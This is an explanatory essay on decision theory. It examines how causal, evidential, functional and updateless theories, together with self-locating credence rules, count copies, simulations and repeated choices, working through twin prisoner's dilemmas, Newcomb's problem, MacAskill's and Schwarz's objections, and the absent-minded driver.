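# Counting the physical implementations of a decision in expected-value reasoning

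## The question and the three places where a count can enter

Expected-value reasoning is the standard way to choose under uncertainty in decision theory. For each option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then chooses the option with the highest sum. Textbook problems mostly assume that a decision happens once, in one place, but several physical systems can carry out the same decision: identical copies of a person, a simulation of her, the same person facing the same choice twice with no memory of the first time, or one program on redundant hardware. Decision theorists disagree about whether the calculation should count such a decision once or once per system, and philosophers of computation disagree about what makes two systems distinct.

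A small example shows the problem. A program has to output either A or B, and ten machines run it on the same input. Each machine acts on its own output, delivering 3 units of some good to the people near it if the output is A and 5 units if it is B. The machines cannot communicate, but the program is deterministic, so all ten output the same letter. Is B better than A by 2 units or by 20?

Each machine is an implementation of the program, meaning a physical system that carries it out. The ten machines are also copies of one another because they share the same input and procedure. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations, from agents that merely act alike in every relevant situation. A count could include either kind.

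### What each decision theory credits to the choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces expected value with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His mistake is that studying raises the probability of passing. The probabilities in the sum therefore have to depend on the option:

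EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over its possible outcomes, and U(o) is the value of o. The main decision theories share this formula but interpret "P(o if a)" differently, and the interpretation determines how many machines the sum includes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of outcome o given that one does act a. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act that makes the expected value of the world highest, conditional on doing it. If an agent on one of the ten machines outputs B, that is conclusive evidence that the other nine also output B, so under EDT the agent values B at 50 units and A at 30.

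Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The encyclopedia's motivating example is a coin of unknown bias, where one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will too, but does not cause it to. When an agent that follows CDT compares acts, it holds fixed everything its act does not affect, including what the other nine machines do. If it expects those machines to deliver c, it compares 3 + c with 5 + c, and so attributes only one machine's effects to its choice.

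*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third reading, in which the agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results across everything that implements that function. The paper's analogy is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone reasoning about a different answer would imagine it on both screens. Likewise, when the agent on the ten machines imagines its function returning B, it imagines all ten machines outputting B. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore gives 50 against 30, the same totals as EDT.

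EDT and FDT can give different answers when a correlation does not run through a shared computation. Suppose there is an eleventh machine with unrelated software, and a fault in the common power supply pushes every machine towards B. Under EDT, the agent's own choice of B is evidence of the fault and so of what the eleventh machine does, and that machine's delivery goes into the sum. FDT leaves the delivery out because the eleventh machine does not compute the agent's function. The smoking lesion, a stock problem, has the same structure. A lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, so abstaining is evidence of not having the lesion but does not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares use this problem against EDT, though they grant that refined versions of EDT avoid the bad advice. FDT also has a gap that matters a good deal for counting. It needs a map of which things depend on the function's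 output as an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for drawing one.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai treats the physical world as a large program that calls the agent's code, S, as a subroutine. On receiving input X, the agent looks for every place where the world-program calls S with X, works out how the world would run for each possible output, and returns the best one. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a version that chooses a whole policy, a map f from inputs to outputs. The agent computes

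EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every f, where E runs over the ways the world might go and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It then applies the best f to whatever input arrives.

The agent never updates on which implementation it is. A world that its input seems to rule out keeps its prior weight in the sum, as long as something in that world depends on the agent's output. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." For the ten machines, UDT again gives 30 and 50.

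So under CDT the count is one machine, and under the other three theories it is ten. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise the underlying question by asking whether one of two robots with the same experiences and source code should act as if her decisions control both. They answer that it depends on where she draws the boundary around "yourself".

### Credence about which machine one is

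Now suppose a fair coin decides how many machines run the program, with one running it after heads and ten after tails. The agent on a machine can't see the coin or any other machine, so it is unsure how the coin landed and which machine it is on. A complete list of the machines would not settle which one it is on. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about which person or copy one is, or what time it is, rather than about what the world is like.

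There are two main rules for setting such credences, and Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states both. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one keeps the prior probability of each world and then reasons as if one were a random draw from the observers in that world who belong to one's reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if one were a random draw from all the observers one might be, across all the possible worlds. If world w has prior probability P(w) and contains N(w) such observers, the credence in being one particular observer in w is

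SSA: P(w) / N(w)

SIA: P(w) / Σ P(v)N(v), where the sum runs over all possible worlds v.

In the example of the coin and the machines, SSA leaves tails at 1/2 and gives each of the ten tails machines 1/20. SIA gives each of the eleven possible positions 1/11, so tails gets 10/11. The labels "halfer" and "thirder" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether experimenters wake a sleeper once, or wake her twice and erase her memory in between. SSA, as usually applied, gives a credence of 1/2 to the result that leads to one waking, and SIA gives it 1/3.

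Writers use "SIA" in two ways. Bostrom used it for an assumption added to SSA, and Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, likewise writes that Sleeping Beauty arguably shows one should "also" accept SIA. Armstrong, like most people now, uses "SIA" for the combination of SSA and that added assumption.

SSA requires a reference class, an awkward feature that SIA lacks. Suppose the class includes M bystanders who exist whether the coin lands heads or tails. A random member of the class is on a machine with probability 1/(1 + M) after heads and 10/(10 + M) after tails, so finding oneself on a machine now favours tails. The credence in tails is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.85 with ten, and about 0.908 with a thousand, which is very close to the 10/11 that SIA gives. Armstrong notes this shift towards SIA and finds it puzzling, because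 the boundary of the class can seem rather arbitrary.

### What it takes to be one of the ten

All of this assumes that someone can count the implementations. For computers that people build, *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) describes a simple convention in which the builders identify the system's initial state, perhaps coarsely described, with the input and its final state with the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a more general formulation, in which a computation consists of transitions between abstract states. A physical system implements the computation if there is a mapping from physical states to abstract ones such that, for each transition from s1 to s2, whenever the system is in a state that maps onto s1, it goes on to a state that maps onto s2. Without limits on the mapping, this condition is too easy to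 satisfy, since even a rock warming in the sun can count as implementing a simple circuit. Rival accounts therefore add conditions about causes or about what the system would have done in other states.

The count N is only as definite as the account of implementation behind it. Ten boxes in ten buildings are easy to count, but it is unclear whether one box with two processors running in lockstep counts as one implementation or two.

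### Where the number enters

N can enter an expected-value sum through the consequences the agent attributes to its act. CDT and the other theories above differ on whether, with ten machines, the payoff from one output is counted once or ten times.

The count can also enter through credence. Under SIA, a world with ten implementations gets ten times the weight, relative to a world with one, that its prior alone would give it, before the agent considers any act. So a CDT agent that takes itself to control only one machine may still be sensitive to N. Cooper and colleagues contrast two treatments of an agent who suspects that someone is simulating her to predict her. If she thinks she might be in the simulation, she is unsure whether her choice influences her physical act or the prediction. On views like FDT, it influences both, so the second implementation adds a consequence of her choice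 rather than another possibility about where she is.

The last place a count can enter is value. In the opening example, the beneficiaries were ordinary people living near the machines, and ten deliveries did ten times the good of one. Suppose instead that the 5 units are the wellbeing of a mind running on each machine, and that the ten minds are exactly alike. Ten identical runs might make ten experiences, a view Bostrom calls Duplication, or only one, a view he calls Unification. Even if they make ten, the total depends on what the agent cares about. Armstrong separates agents who sum everyone's wellbeing, agents who average it, and selfish agents who value only their own. For the ten minds, these give 50, 5 and 5 respectively. He also describes agents devoted to some outside cause, who disregard the minds' wellbeing and value only the combined output.

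### When the number cancels

None of this affects what the program should output in the opening example. Let u(a) be the payoff that one implementation adds when the output is a, and suppose that each of the N implementations adds the same payoff, separately from the rest. Then the total is

V(a) = u(a) + u(a) + … + u(a) = N × u(a)

Since N is positive, N × u(B) exceeds N × u(A) exactly when u(B) exceeds u(A). If u(B) is 5 and u(A) is 3, an agent who counts the payoff once and an agent who counts it ten times will both choose B, and will disagree only about whether it is better by 2 or by 20. Uncertainty about the payoff doesn't change the ranking, because the expected total is N times the expected payoff. Uncertainty about N doesn't change it either, provided that N is independent of both the choice and the payoff per machine, because the common factor is then the expected value of N.

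Armstrong uses the same kind of rescaling for Sleeping Beauty. One sort of selfish agent there has half the expected utility of an agent who sums everyone's wellbeing, and the two make the same choices. A common factor leaves an agent's choices unchanged only if it multiplies everything the agent is comparing. Armstrong notes that the factor of two does matter for a single agent who mixes the selfish and summing preferences, because the summing part then gets more weight.

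There are five ways for that to fail, all of them easy to build from the ten machines.

**N differs between possible worlds.** Go back to the coin, with one machine after heads and ten after tails. Let A pay 12 units per machine after heads and nothing after tails, and let B pay 2 units per machine after tails and nothing after heads. If the agent uses SSA and counts only its own machine, A is worth 6 and B is worth 1. If it keeps SSA but credits itself with every machine, as under EDT, A is still worth 6 and B is worth ½ × 10 × 2 = 10. If it uses SIA and counts only its own machine, as under CDT, A is worth 12/11 and B is worth 20/11. The last two calculations rank the options the same way and in the same proportion, which is an instance of Armstrong's observation that EDT with SSA generally decides like CDT with SIA. (Using SIA and also crediting every machine would be double counting: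 the ten machines would enter as a factor of a hundred.)

**The options change N.** Suppose the operators predict the program's output and rent ten machines if they expect A but five if they expect B. A then yields 10 × 3 = 30 units and B yields 5 × 5 = 25. A CDT agent treats the number of rented machines as fixed, so it still prefers B.

**N multiplies some effects and not others.** Suppose a licence fee of 12 units is charged once if any machine outputs B, no matter how many do. Then A is worth 3N and B is worth 5N − 12. B is better only when N is greater than 6, so a single machine should output A, while ten machines should output B.

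**The effects interact.** If every B is the same flood warning to the same town, the first warning may be worth 5 units and the other nine worth nothing. Ten machines that output B would then achieve 5 units in total, compared with 30 for A.

**The agent is unsure which decision theory is right.** Suppose CDT favours A by 4 units, while FDT favours B by 1 unit for each machine running the program. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in CDT and 0.2 in FDT might compare 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 with 0.2 × N, where N is the number of machines, and switch from A to B once N exceeds 16. This assumes that units of value are comparable across the two theories, which is not obvious.

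## Identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma, and the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 unit if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose the players are identical twins in the sense that they run the same decision procedure on the same inputs, in separate rooms, so one decision has two implementations. Each twin still cares only about her own payoff.

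A CDT agent takes her twin's choice as given. If she thinks the twin will cooperate with probability q, then

EU(cooperate) = 3q

EU(defect) = 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q units, which is between 1 and 2 whatever she believes about her twin. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each ends up with 1 unit.

An EDT agent expects her twin to make the same choice she does, so she compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. An FDT agent makes the same comparison, because changing the output of her decision function would change the choice made in both rooms.

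An agent who cooperates for either of these reasons counts two acts but only one payoff, her own. An agent can also count one act and two payoffs. Suppose each twin wants to maximize the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating raises it whatever the other twin does, and a CDT agent cooperates too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He thinks defecting is the rational choice for selfish twins, though he accepts that twins who cooperate do better. He writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others.

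### Evidence and shared functions

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins "subjunctive dependence", which also holds between their two calculators. An FDT agent asks what would happen if the reasoning she and her twin are both going through ended in cooperation, rather than what her cooperating would tell her about her twin.

EDT and FDT give the same totals with perfect copies, but they differ when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose an EDT agent thinks her twin will match her choice with probability r, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is then worth 3r, and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so she cooperates if r is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71, regardless of why the choices match.

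An FDT agent does need to know why the twins' choices match. Let s be her credence that the twin runs the same function, and suppose that otherwise the twin tosses a fair coin. The twin then matches her with probability (1 + s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 when s exceeds 3/7, so EDT and FDT agents start cooperating at the same value of s. Suppose instead that the players run different functions, but a shared upbringing makes them likely to choose alike. An FDT agent then sets s to zero and defects, even if the two match nine times in ten, while an EDT agent cooperates.

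### The chooser and her simulation

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure as the twins' dilemma. A chooser faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares make the parallel easy to see in their own twin dilemma, where a twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the other player and defecting is worth $1,000 to the defector.

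A CDT agent ordinarily takes both boxes, because the opaque box is already full or empty and the second box adds $1,000 either way. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing has one of $11,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

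An FDT agent also takes one box if the predictor has an accurate model of her decision function, since the model is in effect a twin inside the predictor's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this differs from the smoking lesion, where abstaining is evidence of good health but doesn't cause it. A CDT agent will eagerly accept a binding commitment to one-box if it is offered before the predictor predicts, but he will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke if it is offered before the cancer spreads. So even by causal standards, something about the predictor depends on how the agent decides, but nothing about the lesion does.

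Suppose the predictor works by simulating the chooser in detail and watching which boxes the simulation takes. If the simulation is good enough, the chooser can't tell from her experience whether she is the real person or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues work out what follows for a CDT agent who gives each possibility a credence of one half.

If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and the real person gets $1,000,000 more than he otherwise would, whatever he does next. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

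½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing can be better even if the chooser's credence that she is the simulation is far below one half. If that credence is p, one-boxing is better when p × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000, which holds for any p above 1/1001.

An EDT or FDT agent who assumes that the simulation is perfect compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, a difference of $999,000, which is twice the CDT agent's $499,500. The CDT agent considers the effects of the two implementations one at a time and weights each by her credence that it is her own, so she calculates the average effect of an implementation, while the others calculate the total. If the predictor runs a second simulation and ignores the result, the CDT agent could be in any of three places, and her advantage from one-boxing falls to $999,000 / 3 = $333,000, but her choice stays the same.

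### Whose money the simulation wants

This calculation assumes that the simulated chooser wants the real person to have the money. Suppose instead that she wants money only for herself, and that the predictor switches her off as soon as she has chosen. Filling the real box is then worth nothing to her, so the expected advantage of one-boxing becomes −$500 and she takes both boxes. The argument for one-boxing needs her to be only slightly generous. If she values a dollar for the real person at w times a dollar for herself, and her credence that she is simulated is one half, she should one-box whenever w is greater than 1/1000.

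Cooper and colleagues avoid the issue by giving the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, so that a simulated agent wants whatever the real one wants. That seems right for someone who would still care about a particular person's future after learning that she was a simulation of him, but wrong for someone who cares selfishly about herself, whether she turns out to be the real agent or the simulated one.

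The twins' dilemma is more demanding in this respect. Call the twins Ann and Beth, and suppose a CDT agent doesn't know which twin she is but cares only about Ann's payoff. If she expects both to cooperate, cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 2 units if she is Ann (3 instead of 5) and raises it by 3 if she is Beth (3 instead of 0), for an average gain of half a unit. If she expects both to defect, the average gain from cooperating is 1.5 units. So she cooperates. But if she cares about whichever twin she turns out to be, her uncertainty makes no difference, because either twin gets 2 more units by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects.

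### How far causal decision theory can follow

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach works in general, so that a CDT agent with suitable self-locating beliefs can always endorse the ex ante optimal policy. They judge policies by an evidential standard, namely how much an agent can expect to get given that she has the policy. The choice of standard matters because if a predictor relies on the chooser's DNA at birth, a CDT agent who commits to a policy at any later time will still commit to two-boxing, since her commitment comes too late to affect the prediction.

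The rule for self-locating credence also matters in their example of a 75%-accurate predictor, who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of one-boxing is $750,000, and that of two-boxing is $251,000. There is one chooser after heads and two after tails, so SSA gives a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and SIA gives 1/3.

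With $1,000,000 at stake, a CDT agent takes one box under either rule. With $2,500 in the opaque box, the two rules disagree:

| Basis of the calculation | Advantage of one-boxing, $1,000,000 prize | Advantage of one-boxing, $2,500 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante policy | $499,000 | $250 |
| CDT with SIA | $332,667 | $167 |
| CDT with SSA | $249,250 | −$125 |

The SIA figures are the ex ante figures divided by 1.5, the expected number of choosers. The SSA figures aren't proportional to the ex ante figures. For the smaller prize, SSA leads a CDT agent to take both boxes even though one-boxing is the better policy.

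The general result for exact copies goes back to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 1997. It uses a version of CDT in which an agent looks for a "ratifiable" policy, one that she has no causal reason to depart from if she expects to follow it. Suppose she shifts her policy slightly towards some action. Every implementation shifts with it, and for a small enough shift the total effect is the sum of the effects of changing each implementation alone. A CDT agent who uses SIA computes this same sum, divided by the expected number of implementations. So a policy is ratifiable for her exactly when the ex ante payoff has no upward slope from that policy towards any action, which is always true of the ex ante optimal policy.

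Other policies can pass it as well, including terrible ones, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. Cooper and colleagues give an example with two twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea's payoffs are the ones above, except that mutual defection gives her 2. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and has to choose on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

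F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The same behaviour would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, then did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so SIA gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being a simulation.

Three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea: always defecting, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. If she cooperates with probability p, her ex ante payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², or about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 for the three policies. The third has the highest payoff of any policy, ratifiable or not, and the second has the lowest. A CDT agent with these beliefs may follow the best policy, but CDT gives her no reason to prefer it to the other two.

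Theodora doesn't need to actually run simulations. The exact construction works when the dependence is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. For any other continuous dependence, Cooper and colleagues use a series of simulation models that get closer and closer to it. When the dependence is also differentiable, they can replace the simulations with a weight for each dependant (anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy) and a rule for how the agent's action translates into the dependant's. They call this "Generalised Generalised Thirding" and prove that it always makes the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable.

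These weights are measures, so they needn't be whole numbers, and the problem doesn't determine their values. In another version of the example, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. One choice of weights gives her a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora on one awakening or the other. A model with a single simulation for each of the three choices gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both support always cooperating, which is the best policy here. Since 2/3 would work just as well, 5/6 is hard to read as Dorothea's opinion about who she is. The numbers seem instead to represent how strongly Theodora's choices depend on Dorothea's.

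Some problems are beyond any such bookkeeping. A dependence can jump, as in Nozick's original statement of Newcomb's problem, which includes a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty if the chooser randomises at all. Cooper and colleagues prove that when jumps are possible, there is a problem whose only ex ante optimal policy isn't ratifiable under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. Under a "reasonable" theory, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that her action makes that copy's matching action more likely, and gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. They also need dependants to randomise independently each time they choose, and they show that this assumption can't be dropped either.

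Finally, a CDT agent has to be willing to identify with things she could tell apart from herself. If the twins wear different-coloured shoes, each can see from her shoes which one she is. If she then gives no credence to being the other, CDT leads her to defect again, although the shoes have nothing to do with how either twin decides.

### Neal on real and fantastic predictors

In his August 2026 paper, Neal gives a CDT answer that depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predict whatever most people in the category have done. These predictions could be accurate enough for EDT to favour taking one box. Neal argues that a chooser who faces such a predictor should take both boxes, because nothing he does now affects which category he was in.

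Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, which is not currently possible and may never be. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where having a mind depends on how a system works and not what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experience as the real person. The chooser then couldn't know whether he was the real person or the simulation, and Neal concludes that both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. He acknowledges that some people will think this breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem.

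One could object that a person knows he is conscious, and so knows he isn't a simulation. This assumes that the simulation isn't conscious. Even if it isn't, when the chooser decides partly because he is certain he is conscious, a simulation has to reach the same certainty and act on it to predict his choice reliably.

Neal also finds that if single simulations are unreliable, and the predictor runs several to compensate, the chooser may do best to randomise. As an invented example, suppose the predictor misreads each simulation 10% of the time and goes with the majority, and that the simulated choosers randomise independently. The best policy then depends on the number of implementations. With 15 simulations, it is to one-box for certain, but with 17, a chooser does slightly better by occasionally taking both boxes. Each of the 17 simulated choosers affects the prediction only if the other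 16 readings split evenly, which happens about once in 18,000 times if every simulated chooser means to one-box. That is rare enough for the extra $1,000 to outweigh the added risk of an empty box.

Neal doesn't extend his one-boxing answer to the prisoner's dilemma, where he thinks defecting is correct under the usual assumptions.

### Which processes run the function

All the FDT calculations above depend on a fact about which systems implement the agent's decision function. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in showing a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If a minus sign marks negative numbers in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, and the two run different algorithms. If it marks positive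 numbers in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation.

If MacAskill is right, whether the predictor's simulation runs the chooser's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. An FDT agent should then one-box under one interpretation and two-box under another. Mapping accounts of physical computation tend to make this problem worse, because they let a single process run very many algorithms at once. MacAskill's example is some part of the US economy that happens to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

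A fairly good reply to the calculator example is that relabelling doesn't destroy the connection between the two outputs. Anyone who knows one calculator's output can work out the other's, whatever the symbols mean. Similarly, if two prisoners run the same program in notations that swap upper and lower case, each can work out that if she cooperates, the other will too. Cooper and colleagues allow for such cases with a rule that translates the agent's action into a differently labelled action by the dependant. But they start from a given dependence between the agent and her surroundings, so they don't need to specify which dependences come from a shared algorithm. FDT does need to specify this, since it is supposed to ignore other correlations.

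The reply is also weaker for systems that are merely similar. If a woman's function had returned "defect", it is unclear whether her brother's slightly different function would have done so too. She can have a credence about what he'll do given what she does, but that is the evidence an EDT agent would use.

MacAskill makes a related complaint about predictors. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes by nationality. She isn't running anything like the chooser's algorithm, so an FDT agent would presumably take both boxes. MacAskill believes most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem that was meant to motivate it. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed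 to depend on how the predictor worked. Neal would disagree, since his own answer depends on the predictor's method.

Another worry is that a lesion and a predictor are two ends of a spectrum. One can make a physical process gradually more complicated until it counts as an agent making predictions, and MacAskill finds it implausible that some tiny change should switch the right choice from two boxes to one. The credence s from the twins' dilemma might help. As an agent gradually becomes more confident that a process runs her function, the advantage of two-boxing shrinks smoothly to zero and then reverses, which is how expected-value comparisons normally behave. But this still requires that there be a fact about whether the process runs her function, so it doesn't help someone who accepts MacAskill's argument about the calculators.

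### Supposing that a function returns something else

Even if it's settled which systems run the function, an FDT agent has to imagine the function returning an output it doesn't return. That is mathematically impossible, and Schwarz objects that there are no good models for supposing such a thing. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but those proofs allow any valid inference, and every statement follows from a contradiction. By that standard, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

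Schwarz doesn't see why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses A in this situation, an ordinary claim that might be true or false. Another repair is to ask what she would expect if she learned that her function returned A. But learning this could also tell her about her genes. If some gene makes people likely to two-box, and the predictor just checks for the gene, an agent who reasons this way will one-box, which is the kind of choice FDT was supposed to avoid. FDT's critics think there isn't really a theory to assess until someone supplies a general method for evaluating these suppositions.

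Schwarz also objects to how many people's decisions FDT counts as implementations of one's own. In his "Procreation" case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather have a miserable life than none. An FDT agent counts his father's decision as another implementation of his own, so he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent doesn't have children and has a better life. One commenter replied that the story becomes inconsistent if you ask why the grandfather had children, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that he never meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, and that without certainty there is no contradiction.

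MacAskill's "Bomb" case is a starker version of the same objection. A chooser must take one of two open boxes: Left, which contains a live bomb, or Right, which is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the chooser and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note saying that she predicted Right. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, although the chooser can see the bomb and will burn to death, while CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

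For an FDT agent, choosing a policy of taking Left means accepting a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death to save $100, which is a good trade for anyone who values her life at less than $10²⁶. Her defenders say that if the predictor was accurate, "she takes Left and the bomb is there" isn't possible, so she shouldn't include it among the outcomes she compares. The disagreement is then about what a chooser should hold fixed, though this defense will sound strange to someone who is looking at the bomb.

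The simulation argument gives a less one-sided result. If the simulated chooser sees the same note, both policies are ratifiable for a CDT agent who uses SIA and wants the real person to live. If she expects to take Right, there's a good chance that she is the real person and that Left would kill her, so she sticks with Right. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because a real person would almost never see this note. Switching to Right would then put a bomb in front of a real person who is about to take Left, so she sticks with Left. However, MacAskill stipulates that the chooser is certain what her action would bring about, which removes any doubt about being a simulation and leaves FDT as the only theory that tells her to take Left.

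### Whether a copy is oneself

The argument so far depends on the unexamined claim that she might be the simulation. Some people deny that having exactly the same physical structure is enough to make two people the same person. If someone built a perfect duplicate of a woman in an identical room, there would be two people, and only one would have a body continuous with hers. She could reasonably object to a machine that killed her and left the duplicate in her place, even if nobody else ever noticed.

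The opposing view is that a person is a pattern, not a particular body. If two identical people are in identical rooms, there is no fact beyond the physical ones about which of them is "you". The word refers to both until they start to see different things. When "you" raise your hand, two hands go up, which is no more mysterious than one person having two hands. Holders of this view also argue that if something destroyed and rebuilt a person's body many times a second, she would have the same memories and wouldn't notice, so it's hard to see what she would lose. The usual reply is that people can care about things they would never notice. That seems right, but it doesn't show that bodily continuity is worth caring about.

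Twins in a prisoner's dilemma don't need to share a whole pattern of thought. Two people may reason identically about a simple game and still draw different pictures if asked to draw whatever they like. When they share only the procedure they use for the game, it is more natural to say that this procedure controls both players' moves than that either player controls the other's.

Much of the case for cooperating doesn't depend on which view of personal identity is right. An EDT agent who compares 3 with 1 needs her twin's choice to match her own, which it can do even if she regards her twin as a stranger. Identity matters more for a CDT agent. Suppose two exact copies each choose between keeping 1 unit and giving the other copy 2 units. Each gets 1 if both keep and 2 if both give. A CDT agent who cares only about herself and thinks of the other copy as someone else keeps the 1. If she believes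 that she is the pattern both copies share, and that whatever either copy receives comes to her, she gives the 2.

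## The absent-minded driver, who makes one choice at two exits

A person who forgets having made a choice is in much the same position as a pair of copies. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar who is planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that he will have forgotten the first by the time he reaches the second.

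Unlike the twins, the driver is one person with one payoff. The number of times he chooses also depends on what he chooses, since he reaches the second exit only if he continues at the first.

### The plan made in the bar

If the driver has to do the same thing at every exit, he gets 0 by leaving and 1 by continuing, so he should plan to continue. He can do better by randomising afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

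V(p) = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin at each exit.

### The calculation at the wheel

Suppose he follows this plan on nine trips and gets exactly the average results. On three trips he leaves at the first exit, on two he gets home, and on four he ends up at the motel. He sees the first exit nine times and the second six times, so when he sees an exit, his credence that it is the first should be 9/15, or 3/5. For any p, this way of counting gives a credence of 1/(1 + p), as does SIA.

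Now he reviews the plan at an exit, and considers continuing with some other probability q. If this is the first exit, q will apply at both exits and is worth 4q − 3q². If it is the second, q is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. Weighting these by his credences, he gets

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So he wants to leave twice as often as he planned, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. If he follows this reasoning on every trip, his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1.

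The driver goes wrong by counting the second exit twice, once as a consequence of his choice and once as a place he might be. Let r be the probability of continuing at the first exit and s the probability of continuing at the second, so that a trip is worth r(4 − 3s). When both are 2/3, raising r adds value at a rate of 2 and raising s reduces it at the same rate. The effects cancel, which is why 2/3 is the best plan. At the wheel, the driver includes both effects in the case where he is at the first exit, then includes the effect of s again in the case where he is at the second. Per trip, his sum is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so he concludes that he should continue less often.

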